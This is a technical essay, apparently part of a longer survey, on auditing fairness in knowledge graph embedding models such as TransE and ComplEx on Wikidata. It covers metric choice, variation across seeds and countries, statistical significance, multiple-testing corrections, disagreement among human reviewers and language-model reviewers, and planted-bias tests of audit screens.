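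*k-hop Fairness* (Marey, Viard and Laclau, 2026) raises another objection to the usual comparison of links within and between groups. A model can satisfy this measure by recommending links between groups where they already mix, while people in segregated parts of the network remain isolated. The paper therefore measures fairness separately for people two links apart, three links apart and so on. The calculation takes time proportional to the square of the number of entities. Schwertmann and colleagues' dataset has 1.27 million people, or about 1.6 trillion ordered pairs, so an auditor would probably have to work on a sample.

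### Matching the metric to the question

An auditor can avoid much of this confusion by writing down the question before choosing the metric. In the table, "lawyer" stands for any occupation, and "men" and "women" stand for any two groups.

| Question | Metric | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model equally likely to call a man or a woman a lawyer? | Selection rate | An accurate model fails if the record is unequal |
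| Who makes up the people it calls lawyers? | Share of those predicted | Depends on how many men and women are in the data |
| When it calls someone a lawyer, is it right equally often? | Precision | Ignores the lawyers it misses |
| Does it find the same proportion of real lawyers? | Recall | Ignores the people it wrongly calls lawyers |
| Does it mislabel other people as lawyers equally often? | False positive rate | Gaps look tiny for rare occupations |
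| Would it rate the same person differently if it took them to be more male? | Translational likelihood | Sizes aren't comparable across models |
| Who gets the top places in a list? | NDKL or share of attention | Depends on the target mix |

Precision matters most for a program that adds missing occupations to a public graph without review, because each wrong prediction becomes a false statement about someone. Recall matters more for a tool that suggests people for an editor to check, because the editor can reject wrong suggestions but can't see people the tool left out.

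The auditor also has to know whether a prediction helps or harms the person. Chouldechova analyses the case in which defendants with a high-risk label receive harsher penalties, but notes that some risk scores are used to decide who gets support, so the label can help. Occupation labels differ in the same way. A model that wrongly calls Muslims terrorists more often than Catholics does them serious harm, but the same gap in false positive rates might even help them if the label were "entrepreneur".

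## Whether audit results hold for other models, data and countries

Two auditors who use the same metric can reach different conclusions if they train different models or study people from different countries. Retraining the same model can also change its predictions. Some of this variation is real, and some comes from small samples or from how researchers built their lists and labels.

### Thirteen places and two models

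Das and colleagues measured gender bias in occupations for 12 countries and the Arabian Peninsula. They combined the Wikidata triples about citizens of these places into one graph of 22 million triples and trained TransE and ComplEx on it. They then applied translational likelihood to each place separately and listed the 20 most male-leaning and 20 most female-leaning occupations.

They compared lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 20 share five occupations, they have 35 distinct occupations between them, so the similarity is 5/35 = 0.14. The table shows the average similarity between a place's list and the other 12.

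| Lists | TransE | ComplEx |
|---|---|---|
| United States, male-leaning | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| All 13 places, male-leaning | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| All 13 places, female-leaning | 0.44 | 0.22 |

A similarity of 0.32 means about ten shared occupations, and 0.15 means about five. TransE's lists varied less between places than ComplEx's in 25 of the 26 comparisons; the exception was India's male-leaning list. This contradicts the abstract by Das and colleagues, which calls ComplEx "more robust to the choice of demographics".

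The body of the paper reports that TransE favours generic occupations, whereas ComplEx picks out local ones, such as sitarist in India and Islamic jurist in Arabia. It attributes the differences between places to culture, but for ComplEx there is a simpler explanation. All 13 places share one set of embeddings, and under ComplEx a nudge changes an occupation's score by the same amount for every person. If the code follows the printed formula, each occupation has the same bias score everywhere, and two places' lists can differ only because the places have different occupations to rank.

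The number of occupations runs from 100 in Kenya to 1,886 in the United States. Kenya, Arabia and South Africa have the fewest, and their male-leaning ComplEx lists differ most from the others. The ComplEx results therefore probably reflect which jobs editors have recorded in each place more than local differences in bias.

The two models also produced different lists for the same place. For the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom, their top-20 lists shared no male-leaning or female-leaning occupations. The closest match was Kenya's female-leaning list, with a similarity of 0.18, or six shared occupations, but two random lists of 20 from Kenya's 100 occupations would share four on average. Across all 13 places, random lists would share about 13 occupations in total, while the real male-leaning lists shared 17 and the female-leaning lists 22.

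The two models agreed on the most biased occupations only slightly more often than expected by chance. They may agree more on the rest, since a top 20 leaves out nearly all the occupations in a large country. Comparing the full rankings would show whether the models at least agree on the direction of bias for most occupations.

Das and colleagues also argue that embedding models alter the bias in the data. They took the 20 occupations with the largest differences between the share of men and the share of women in each, and found that most ranked much lower on translational likelihood. But this comparison changes the metric as well as switching from data to model. Unlike translational likelihood, a difference in shares favours common occupations such as politician, so the rankings would probably differ even if a model reproduced the data perfectly.

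### Training the same model twice

An auditor needs to know how much two runs of the same model disagree before attributing a disagreement to the choice of model. Training uses random numbers, and a starting number called the seed determines them all.

Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, trained seven models with five seeds each. RotatE's overall accuracy on FB15k-237 barely changed between runs, yet on average two runs shared only 4.3 of their top ten answers. For nearly a quarter of the queries, no answer was in the top ten of all five runs. TransE was steadier, with nearly eight shared answers out of ten. Using a different graphics card with the same seeds caused about as much variation as changing the seeds. Combining several runs by vote helped but didn't solve the problem.

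Méroué and colleagues studied predictions in general, not bias scores. A bias score that averages over thousands of people should vary less from seed to seed than one list of ten answers, but the seed could still explain some of the close results in earlier audits. Keidar and colleagues downloaded one trained copy of each model for Wikidata5m, so nobody knows whether given name would still rank below citizenship if RotatE were retrained. An auditor could train each model five times and report a difference between models only if it is clearly larger than the differences between runs.

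### Labelling occupations in 21 places

Das worked with a partly different team on *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, which covers 21 places. Their procedure, AuditLP, tests whether a model can recover occupations that the researchers have hidden:

1. Choose an occupation that at least two men and two women in a place have. Delete it from the entries of half the people who have it, keeping the ratio of men to women.
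2. Train embeddings on the remaining triples for that place.
3. Train a classifier to decide whether a person has the occupation. The hidden facts serve as positive examples, and an equal number of people without the occupation serve as negative ones.
4. Compare recall and false positive rates for men and women on the fifth of the examples kept for testing.
5. Label the occupation male-biased, female-biased or neutral.

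The team tested TransE, DistMult, CompGCN (a graph neural network) and GeKC (which turns an embedding model into one that generates triples). These rates are averages across occupations and places.

| Model | Recall, men / women | False positive rate, men / women |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 90% / 86% | 15% / 16% |
| DistMult | 84% / 83% | 17% / 20% |
| CompGCN | 85% / 85% | 13% / 13% |
| GeKC | 90% / 81% | 7% / 7% |

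An auditor using CompGCN would report no average gap in either rate, while one using GeKC would report that the model misses about twice as many women as men.

An occupation is labelled male-biased if recall for men exceeds recall for women by at least a cut-off, and female-biased if the reverse is true. If recall is equal, the label depends on the false positive rates. The team calculated the cut-off from the gaps for all occupations, using the mean minus one standard deviation for gender but the mean plus one standard deviation for age. They describe both as ways of excluding outliers and don't explain why they differ.

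This makes the gender rule far more lenient. Suppose the sizes of the gaps average 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and small gaps are the most common, as in one half of a bell curve.

| | Gender rule | Age rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02 | 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14 |
| Occupations with a larger gap | about 84% | about 16% |

The same set of gaps would lead to five times as many occupations being labelled biased for gender as for age, so the label counts can't show whether gender or age matters more. Under the age rule, an occupation with a gap of 0.05 in both rates would get no label, because neutral occupations need a gap below 0.01.

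The problem is worse if the team kept the sign of each gap when averaging, because the gender cut-off could then be negative and one occupation could count as both male-biased and female-biased.

A low cut-off also labels chance differences as bias. If 100 men and 100 women in a country have an occupation, the procedure hides it for 50 of each and tests on about ten of each. Suppose the classifier finds, on average, 85% of both the men and the women. In a single test, it will still find different numbers of men and women about three times in four. A difference of just one person is a gap of 0.10, so a cut-off of 0.02 would label all of these cases biased.

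### Do the results separate North from South?

The team counted how many occupations in each place met each condition for male bias, female bias or neutrality, then clustered the places by these totals. They report that the clusters separate the Global North from the Global South for all four models, and that this suggests something universal.

For gender, 13 of the 21 places stay on the same side with every model, and the other eight change sides depending on the model. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States are always in the North, and Arabia, Egypt, India, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey are always in the South.

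| Place | TransE | DistMult | CompGCN | GeKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | North | North | North | South |
| Spain | North | North | North | South |
| Argentina | North | North | South | North |
| Israel | North | North | South | North |
| Brazil | South | North | North | South |
| Mexico | North | North | South | South |
| New Zealand | North | North | South | South |
| South Korea | North | North | South | South |

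TransE and DistMult each produced three clusters, and in each case the team merged two into one North on the grounds that their social and economic indicators were close. That reason doesn't hold for DistMult, whose second northern cluster has an average GDP per person of $28,276, nearer to the southern cluster's $12,298 than to the first northern cluster's $47,125.

The clusters may partly reflect how much data Wikidata has on each place. The totals grow with the number of occupations, and the paper mentions no adjustment for this. The earlier study by Das and colleagues gives the number of occupations for twelve of the places. CompGCN's northern cluster contains the eight with the most, from the United States down to Brazil with 527. The other four, India, Argentina, South Africa and Arabia, are outside it and have 430 or fewer.

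CompGCN also groups the same ten countries together for age as for gender, and the amount of data explains this more easily than two kinds of bias. The match is weaker for TransE and GeKC, which both put Argentina in the North and Brazil in the South. Dividing each total by the number of occupations and repeating the clustering would test whether the amount of data is the cause.

The team's lists don't consistently support its further conclusion that intellectual jobs lean male in the North and female in the South, and that physical jobs do the reverse. With CompGCN, the occupations that lean male in the North include swimmer, boxer and tennis player, and with TransE, physician, photographer and businessperson are listed as both male-leaning and female-leaning. Besides, "male-biased" here means that a classifier recovers men's hidden occupations more reliably than women's, which isn't evidence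 about which jobs men and women do.

### When to stop training

The rule for ending training can change a fairness score as much as the choice of debiasing method. Training goes over the data many times, and researchers keep the version of the model that does best on a separate set of examples. In a benchmark of graph neural networks, Sasaki compared three definitions of "best": the highest accuracy, the highest F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and a mixed score that also subtracts points for gaps between groups. With eight methods, seven of them for reducing bias, and four types of network, this gave 96 set-ups.

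On the three knowledge graphs, the stopping rule explained 47% of the variation in the selection-rate gap and about half of the variation in the recall gap. The method explained nearly all the rest, and the type of network only 2% to 4%. On social networks, the stopping rule explained 15% of the variation in the selection-rate gap and 30% in the recall gap. Some of the stopping rule's influence is by design, because the mixed rule favours versions with small gaps.

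A small gap can also mean that the model has learned little, because a model that gives almost everyone the same answer produces similar results for each group whatever the data contain. In YAGO, the gap without any debiasing was 24.4 percentage points with one network and the accuracy rule, and 7.3 points with another network and the mixed rule. The second setup was also less accurate, at 59% compared with 70%, and always choosing the more common class would have been right 52% of the time.

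The Wikidata results make this clearer. All four rows use the same type of network and the accuracy rule.

| Method | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 67.1% | 2.0 points |
| FairGNN | 66.5% | 0.2 points |
| Undersampling | 72.2% | 19.5 points |
| FairSIN | 73.0% | 21.1 points |

About 67% of the labelled people are politicians, so a model could match the first two rows by calling everyone a politician. These models probably do something close to that, which would explain their small gaps even though the record itself has a 56-point gap between men and women. Undersampling and FairSIN are meant to reduce bias, but their gaps are about ten times as large as with no debiasing, apparently because those models learned to tell politicians from other people. Auditors should therefore report, beside every fairness score, how well a model would do by giving everyone the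 same answer.

### The pattern of links

Scores can vary with the shape of the graph, even when the model and stopping rule stay the same. In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) generated 1,024 artificial social networks for each of three settings: political blogs, Facebook friendships and scientific co-authorship. They varied the relative sizes of the two groups in the networks and the level of homophily, the tendency of people to link to others in their own group.

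Marey and colleagues then tried to predict the fairness scores of three ordinary link predictors from measurements of the networks alone. These measurements explained at least 91% of the variation in every case, and homophily accounted for most of that. Other features still mattered after they adjusted for homophily, such as whether one group had more of the highly connected people. Networks with more of this inequality tended to have larger gaps in selection rates, but the same inequality could narrow the gap in recall for one model and widen it for another.

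These networks have only two groups and one kind of link, so the results may not apply directly to knowledge graphs. But Wikidata's structure does differ between countries. The data of Das and colleagues has about 24 triples per person for the United States and 13 for India. An auditor who found more bias in one country could repeat the comparison using only people with similar numbers of triples, to check whether the difference in bias comes from how thoroughly editors have described people in each country.

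### How large a gap chance can produce

Many of these comparisons lack a confidence interval, which is a range of gaps that would be compatible with the data. For the difference between two selection rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the usual 95% interval is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Suppose a model predicts "politician" for 30% of the people with one religion and 20% of everyone else, a group so large that its rate is practically exact. The third column corrects for testing 225 relations by using the stricter Bonferroni threshold of 1 in 4,500, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.69.

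| People in the group | 95% interval for the gap, in points | Interval corrected for 225 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −3 to 23 | −14 to 34 |
| 100 | 1 to 19 | −7 to 27 |
| 500 | 6 to 14 | 2 to 18 |
| 5,000 | 9 to 11 | 8 to 12 |

The gap is ten points in every row. With 50 people, it could easily be due to chance. With 100, an auditor who tested only this religion could report a bias, but one who had screened 225 relations could not. An interval that includes zero means the data are inconclusive, not that the model is fair.

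A fixed threshold does not account for any of this. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed threshold with a statistical test on two standard datasets. A threshold of ten points flagged small groups whose gaps could have been due to chance, and missed a smaller but statistically clear gap in a large group. For groups too small for the formula above, the paper uses a Bayesian method, which combines the observed counts with a starting assumption to calculate a range of plausible gaps.

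Some groups are too small to test for bias. Ferrara and colleagues show that if a model gives 90% of people a negative answer, a group needs at least 35 members, all with negative answers, before an auditor can conclude that the model disadvantages it. By the same reasoning, rare occupations require larger groups. If a model predicts "judge" for 1% of people, a group with no predicted judges needs about 370 members before an auditor can draw the same conclusion. Keidar and colleagues accepted groups with only ten appearances in the test set.

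*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) covers how auditors can work out in advance how many people they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the table, an auditor needs about 165 people in the smaller group for a single test and about 430 for a screen of 225 relations. Many religions and ethnic groups in the extracts that researchers use would have too few people.

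### A less strict correction

If a human will review the flagged relations, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure may be better than Bonferroni because it misses fewer real biases. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged relations. The auditor calculates a p-value for each relation (the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no bias) and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m relations, the auditor finds the last p-value that is no more than 0.05 × its rank / m, then flags that relation and all those earlier in the list.

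| Rank | p-value | Limit for six relations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.008 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.017 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.033 | No |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.042 | No |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.050 | No |

Without a correction, the auditor would flag four relations, and with Bonferroni only the first.

In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to audit models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. They ran 44 tests on two datasets. In data from the Open University, all four models appeared to perform differently for older and younger students, but none of these differences remained after the correction. Gender differences remained for three of the four models. In the other dataset, the gender differences were negligible, and the clear gap was between poorer students and the rest.

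The definition of a correct answer also changed the result. With a pass mark of 40 or 70, the gender gap in the Open University data was statistically significant for every model before the correction, but with a pass mark of 60 it wasn't significant for any of them. Someone auditing a knowledge graph makes a similar choice when deciding which occupations to merge into "other".

Dang and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling whole students instead of individual answers, because one student's answers are related. An auditor of a knowledge graph would likewise resample people instead of triples, because one person may have several occupations. Dang and colleagues calculated p-values by shuffling the group labels 200 times, which can't give a value below 1/201, or about 0.005. Applying the Bonferroni threshold to 225 relations would take about 4,500 shuffles per relation.

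Resampling and shuffling don't measure the variation between training runs, because both use an already trained model. In the Open University data, changing the seed moved the measure of gender bias by up to 0.0034, while the values for the four models ranged only from 0.015 to 0.019. Retraining the models could therefore change their ranking by gender bias.

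## How far human review can be relied on

However an auditor finds the sensitive relations, a person makes the final decision, and people can disagree even about simple facts. In *Implicit Bias in Crowdsourced Knowledge Graphs*, Demartini (2019) asked crowd workers whether Catalonia is part of Spain. A graph would store the answer as one triple, and under Spanish law Catalonia is a region of Spain. But Kraft and Usbeck report that the workers' answers diverged because they had very different beliefs about what counts as true. Reviewers may well disagree even more about whether a relation is sensitive, since no official source can settle that question. *Knowledge Graphs Evolution and Preservation* (2020) proposes that selected reviewers decide whether a bias is an error to fix or a difference of opinion to preserve, but these reviewers could disagree about Catalonia just as the workers did.

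These disagreements often follow people's backgrounds. *Data Bias Management* (Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2023) describes a study in which Republican and Democratic voters in the United States each rated statements by their own party's politicians as more truthful than the other party's voters did. In another study, Americans who labelled videos of people washing their hands gave more negative labels to videos from Africa than to those from Asia. A panel of reviewers with similar backgrounds could therefore agree and still be biased.

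### Which attributes people call fair to use

For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues surveyed 576 people in the United States about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants. Of these, 196 were experienced workers on the task site Mechanical Turk, and the other 380 were a sample that roughly matched the census. Participants rated how fair it would be to use each of ten kinds of information in bail decisions. The table shows the Mechanical Turk workers' answers. The last column, calculated from the others, is the chance that two randomly chosen workers would give the same verdict.

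| Information about the defendant | Unfair | Neutral | Fair | Chance that two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 3% | 3% | 95% | 90% |
| Own criminal history | 3% | 3% | 94% | 89% |
| Substance abuse | 24% | 7% | 68% | 52% |
| Stability of job and home | 29% | 9% | 62% | 48% |
| Personality | 44% | 10% | 46% | 42% |
| Attitudes to crime | 51% | 9% | 40% | 43% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 64% | 7% | 30% | 50% |
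| Criminal history of family and friends | 67% | 7% | 26% | 52% |
| Social life and free time | 70% | 7% | 23% | 55% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 71% | 8% | 21% | 55% |

For eight of the ten items, two people would agree only about half the time, and the group that matched the census agreed even less. People might agree more about legally protected traits, which the ten items don't include. A review of later research, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), reports that people considered it less fair to use race and political affiliation than age and health.

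Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also asked participants to rate eight properties of each item, such as how relevant, reliable and private it was. Participants disagreed most about cause and effect, including whether belonging to a protected group could cause the item. But a single statistical model could predict 88% of the workers' verdicts from their ratings of the properties, compared with 57% for always answering "fair". The researchers conclude that people reason in similar ways but start from different beliefs about the facts.

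This is encouraging, because reviewers don't have to guess at facts that an auditor can measure, such as how strongly given names reveal gender. However, the survey can't rule out that some people first decided an item was unfair and then rated it as irrelevant to match.

A more worrying result for bias audits is that the two properties that concern discrimination made no statistically significant contribution to the predictions. In a pilot survey, participants gave relevance as a reason in 74% of their answers, far more often than anything to do with discrimination. Reviewers who think this way might approve a relation because it seems relevant to people's jobs, without noticing that it is also a proxy for ethnic origin.

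Reviewers' politics and interests also affect what they judge to be fair. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) cites a finding that very liberal people consider the use of such information in bail decisions less fair than very conservative people do. In a randomised survey for *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), people's ratings of an algorithm depended more on whether it had decided in their favour than on whether they had read that it was strongly biased against some groups. A reviewer whose employer wants to release a product may similarly give too little weight to bias.

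People also tend to think of the same few biases. *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd* (2018) asked crowd workers to suggest biases, and 41% of the responses were about gender, while hardly any contained the words "poor" or "rich". Asking more people therefore won't necessarily produce a broader list.

### When experts misread the scores

Experts can misunderstand a score even when they have the published table. Kraft and Usbeck write in their survey that Keidar and colleagues found the position someone plays on a team to be "most consistently gender-biased across embeddings". The table they describe shows how predicted professions differ by team position, and it has no row for gender. Keidar and colleagues scored gender only on their other dataset, FB15k-237. Anyone who relied on the survey might try to correct a gap between men and women that the study had not measured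 in that dataset.

The survey contains two related mistakes. It describes the scores as averages across a large set of relations, although each is an average across the values of a single relation. It also repeats Keidar and colleagues' description of predictive parity as precision, which doesn't match their formula. The second mistake shows how expert reviewers can miss an error in a paper's wording if they check the description but not the equation.

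Even experts who work directly with the data can disagree about what it shows. Demartini and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams of analysts used one dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams came to different conclusions.

An auditor can prevent some misreadings by labelling each score with the full comparison, such as "difference in predicted profession between goalkeepers and everyone else". One reviewer could also explain the score in a sentence, and a second could check that sentence against the formula and the table.

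### Checking scores against the US census

Outside data offer a check that doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions. In *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained TransE on FB5M, a subset of Freebase, and compared the model's gender bias with the proportions of men and women in different occupations in 2018 US census data. They used occupations with at least 400 people in the graph, including both men and women, and matched them to the census categories by hand.

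The three measures tested were group bias, individual bias and translational likelihood. Group bias is the model's average error in linking women to an occupation minus its average error for men, so a positive score means the model associates the occupation more with men. Individual bias estimates how the error for one person would change if the graph listed that person as the other gender. Translational likelihood shifts a person's embedding towards one gender.

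Du and colleagues averaged the individual measures over all the people in an occupation, first with a plain average and then with men and women averaged separately so that the larger group wouldn't dominate. The table shows the correlations with the census, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship.

| Measure | Plain average | Men and women averaged separately |
|---|---|---|
| Group bias | – | 0.668 |
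| Individual bias | 0.480 | 0.610 |
| Translational likelihood | 0.470 | 0.590 |

A correlation of 0.668 means the census figures account for about 45% of the variation in group bias. The reported p-values imply the comparison covered roughly 38 occupations, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.81, wide enough that the ranking of the three measures could easily be due to chance. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018), an earlier study of word embeddings, found a similar correlation of 0.57 with official UK figures for 62 occupations.

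These results are good evidence that the scores reflect real differences in who does which job. They can't show whether a bias is unfair, since a model could match the census by reproducing the effects of past discrimination. Debiasing would also undermine the test. If it removed gender from the embeddings, the remaining scores would be mostly noise and the correlation would fall, even though the model might be fairer.

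Du and colleagues don't report how well a simple count of men and women in the graph would match the census, so readers can't tell whether the embedding scores add anything to the count. The counts and scores differ for some occupations. Men make up 85% of the graph's animators, yet the group bias score for animator leans slightly female. Du and colleagues conclude that the counts strongly affect group bias but don't fully determine it. Kraft and Usbeck overstate this by reporting that the gender ratio did not predict the bias score.

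The census check also covers only one model, one country and one sensitive relation. It compares occupations, so it can't validate a screen's ranking of nationality above gender. For other relations, auditors can at least compare the graph's data with outside sources. *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata* (2021) did this with sources including a list of Black scientists, and found that white people and citizens of European and North American countries were over-represented in Wikidata. Such a comparison can reveal missing people, but it doesn't test a model's bias score.

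### Language models as reviewers

A language model could label hundreds of relations in minutes, and recent studies have tested models on similar tasks. In *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025) used them to find sensitive columns in tables. The model first identifies what kind of data a column contains, then uses the whole table to decide whether the column is sensitive, since an address, for example, may belong to a company instead of a person. On 2,061 hand-labelled columns, this method found 94% of the sensitive ones, compared with 63% for commercial tools.

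A second method gives the model the data-sharing rules for a particular place. A hospital's location may be harmless to publish in one country but dangerous in a war zone, so the model looks up the local policy and cites the relevant passage. United Nations data experts found the model's explanations useful when they checked datasets by hand.

Telkamp and Hulsebos's first test is close to what an auditor needs, but it defines sensitivity by how easily data can identify someone, so an email address is highly sensitive while demographic facts fall into the middle category. An auditor looking for unfair treatment would usually care more about religion than email addresses. A model with a 94% success rate on this test might therefore do much worse at choosing relations for a bias audit.

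*GraphProfiler* (2026) compares models' judgments with people's more directly. Members of the research team judged whether pieces of text supported a model's guess about someone's sensitive attributes. Two people agreed in 72% of cases, and a person and a language model agreed in 77%. If half the correct answers had been "yes", random guessing would have produced 50% agreement, so agreement was not very close in either case.

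*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) reports agreement among people, and between people and models, on whether a word referred to a protected attribute (for instance, whether "black" described a person or a car). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.56 and 0.70 for both comparisons. The models therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, though agreement was only moderate to fairly good in both cases.

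Averages can make agreement look better than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), models gave texts an average privacy rating of 2.6, and people gave them 2.4. The averages could be just as close if the models had rated half the texts far too high and the other half far too low.

Models also differ from people on fairness. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared how models and people judge the division of scarce resources. The models preferred stricter fairness rules than people did, and their answers changed with how the researchers presented the information. Fine-tuning on existing data did little to bring their judgments closer to people's. If the same is true of graph relations, a model may flag too many as sensitive, and a different wording could change which ones it flags.

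A language model therefore seems better suited to suggesting sensitive relations than to ruling relations out. An auditor could ask each question in several wordings and send a relation to human reviewers if the model labels it sensitive in any answer. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the relations labeled harmless, because otherwise nobody would notice the sensitive ones the model missed. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but no model's labels can closely match those of all reviewers when the reviewers themselves disagree.

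### Reviewing one flagged relation

Suppose a screen of Wikidata5m flags country of citizenship. Two reviewers answer the same questions separately and in writing before they compare their answers.

Reviewers start by reading a sample of the relation's triples to learn what it means in the graph. In the case of citizenship, some people have several, and some were citizens of states that no longer exist, so two people born in Warsaw fifty years apart could fall into different groups. Many people have no recorded citizenship, and a comparison of one country with "everyone else" could count them as foreigners.

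Citizenship may stand in for ethnic origin, native language or the period when someone lived. It may also reflect which people editors chose to add, for instance if a country's footballers have entries but most of its scientists don't. Reviewers can test some of these explanations by comparing people from different countries who were born in the same decade or speak the same language.

In this example, the model will suggest occupations for people who have none recorded in Wikidata, and a volunteer will accept or reject each suggestion. Volunteers will waste time on wrong suggestions and accept some of them. If the model never suggests a person's correct occupation, that person will probably remain hard to find.

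To see who is harmed, the reviewers hide the occupations of 200 Kenyan and 200 French scientists and check whether the model's top three suggestions include the right one. Suppose they do for 50% of the Kenyans and 80% of the French. The gap is 30 points, with a 95% interval from about 21 to 39, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The Kenyan scientists are the ones harmed, which the reviewers couldn't have learned from the average score for citizenship.

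The reviewers then repeat the comparison with different settings. Das and colleagues found that two embedding models produced largely different lists of biased occupations, so the reviewers try at least two models and train each several times. They also repeat the comparison using only people with similar numbers of triples. If the gap stays near 30 points in every other run but falls to 5 points in this one, the main cause is probably that the Kenyan scientists have shorter entries.

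Removing citizenship from the embeddings would be the wrong remedy in that case, and could worsen suggestions for people on whom the model already has little data. The reviewers decide to keep the relation, ask volunteers to add facts about Kenyan scientists, and withhold suggestions for very short entries until the gap narrows. They might well decide differently for a tool that ranked job applicants.

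The written record should let someone else repeat or challenge the review. It includes:

- the versions of the graph, model and code, and every setting they tried
- the scores, including those that didn't support the decision
- each reviewer's first answers and any remaining disagreement
- the decision, the reason for it and the use it covers
- a date for the next review and a contact for complaints

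Demartini and colleagues also suggest recording who made each judgment and their relevant background, and showing users the bias so that they can choose how to adjust for it. Kraft and Usbeck likewise recommend publishing the backgrounds of a graph's contributors. These details could help explain one-sided decisions, but reviewers' religion and political opinions are themselves special categories of data under the GDPR. A company could ask reviewers to declare conflicts of interest, and could publish their other details only as totals.

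### A test with planted biases

Auditors can't tell how often a screen is right if nobody knows which relations are really biased. They could find out by planting biases in a graph:

1. Add 100 made-up relations to a graph of people. Each one puts everybody into group A or group B.
2. For 80 of these relations, assign people to the groups at random.
3. For the other 20, plant a link with profession, for example by putting 60% of politicians in group A but only 50% of everyone else. Vary the strength of the link and the sizes of the groups.
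4. Train the embeddings and run the screen several times, without telling the people who run it which relations are which.
5. Count how many biased and unbiased relations the screen flags.

Suppose it produces these results:

| | Planted bias | No bias |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 |

The screen has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and two-thirds of its flags are correct. A real graph might have a much smaller proportion of biased relations. If 10 of 225 relations were biased, the same rates would produce 8 correct flags and about 22 false alarms, so only about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

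An auditor could also use the random relations to set the threshold that Keidar and colleagues left to future work. The auditor could use half of them to find a score that random relations rarely exceed, then use the other half to check how many false alarms that threshold produces.

This test covers differences in who has which profession. To test whether a screen detects unequal recall, the auditor would need to plant a different bias, for example by deleting many of group A's occupation facts before training. Neither version can show whether a screen separates unfair links from harmless ones, because the made-up groups have no social meaning.

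Reviewers also need to be tested. An auditor could give them a table of real relations in which some rows are mislabeled or describe a gap between professions as a gap between men and women. The proportion of these errors they caught would show how likely they were to repeat the survey's mistake about team position.

Nobody appears to have published a planted-bias test of a screen that ranks graph relations. The closest experiment is by Du and colleagues, who added artificial people to FB5M, each with only a gender and an occupation. When an occupation had more men than women, the number of women they added was half the difference, up to 10,000. They then retrained TransE and measured group bias again.

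| Occupation | Group bias before | Group bias after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | 0.0730 | 0.0432 | 41% |
| Physicist | 0.0216 | 0.0022 | 90% |
| Actor | −0.0767 | −0.0653 | 15% |
| Nurse | −0.0980 | −0.0916 | 7% |

All four scores moved towards zero, but by very different amounts. In another experiment, Du and colleagues estimated how much each triple contributed to an occupation's bias, removed between 500 and 5,000 of the most influential ones and retrained the model. The estimated and actual changes in bias correlated above 0.95 for every occupation. Group bias therefore responds to known changes in the data, and a screen would need that response to find planted biases. But the experiments included only gender and had no unbiased relations for comparison, so they can't provide a false alarm rate.
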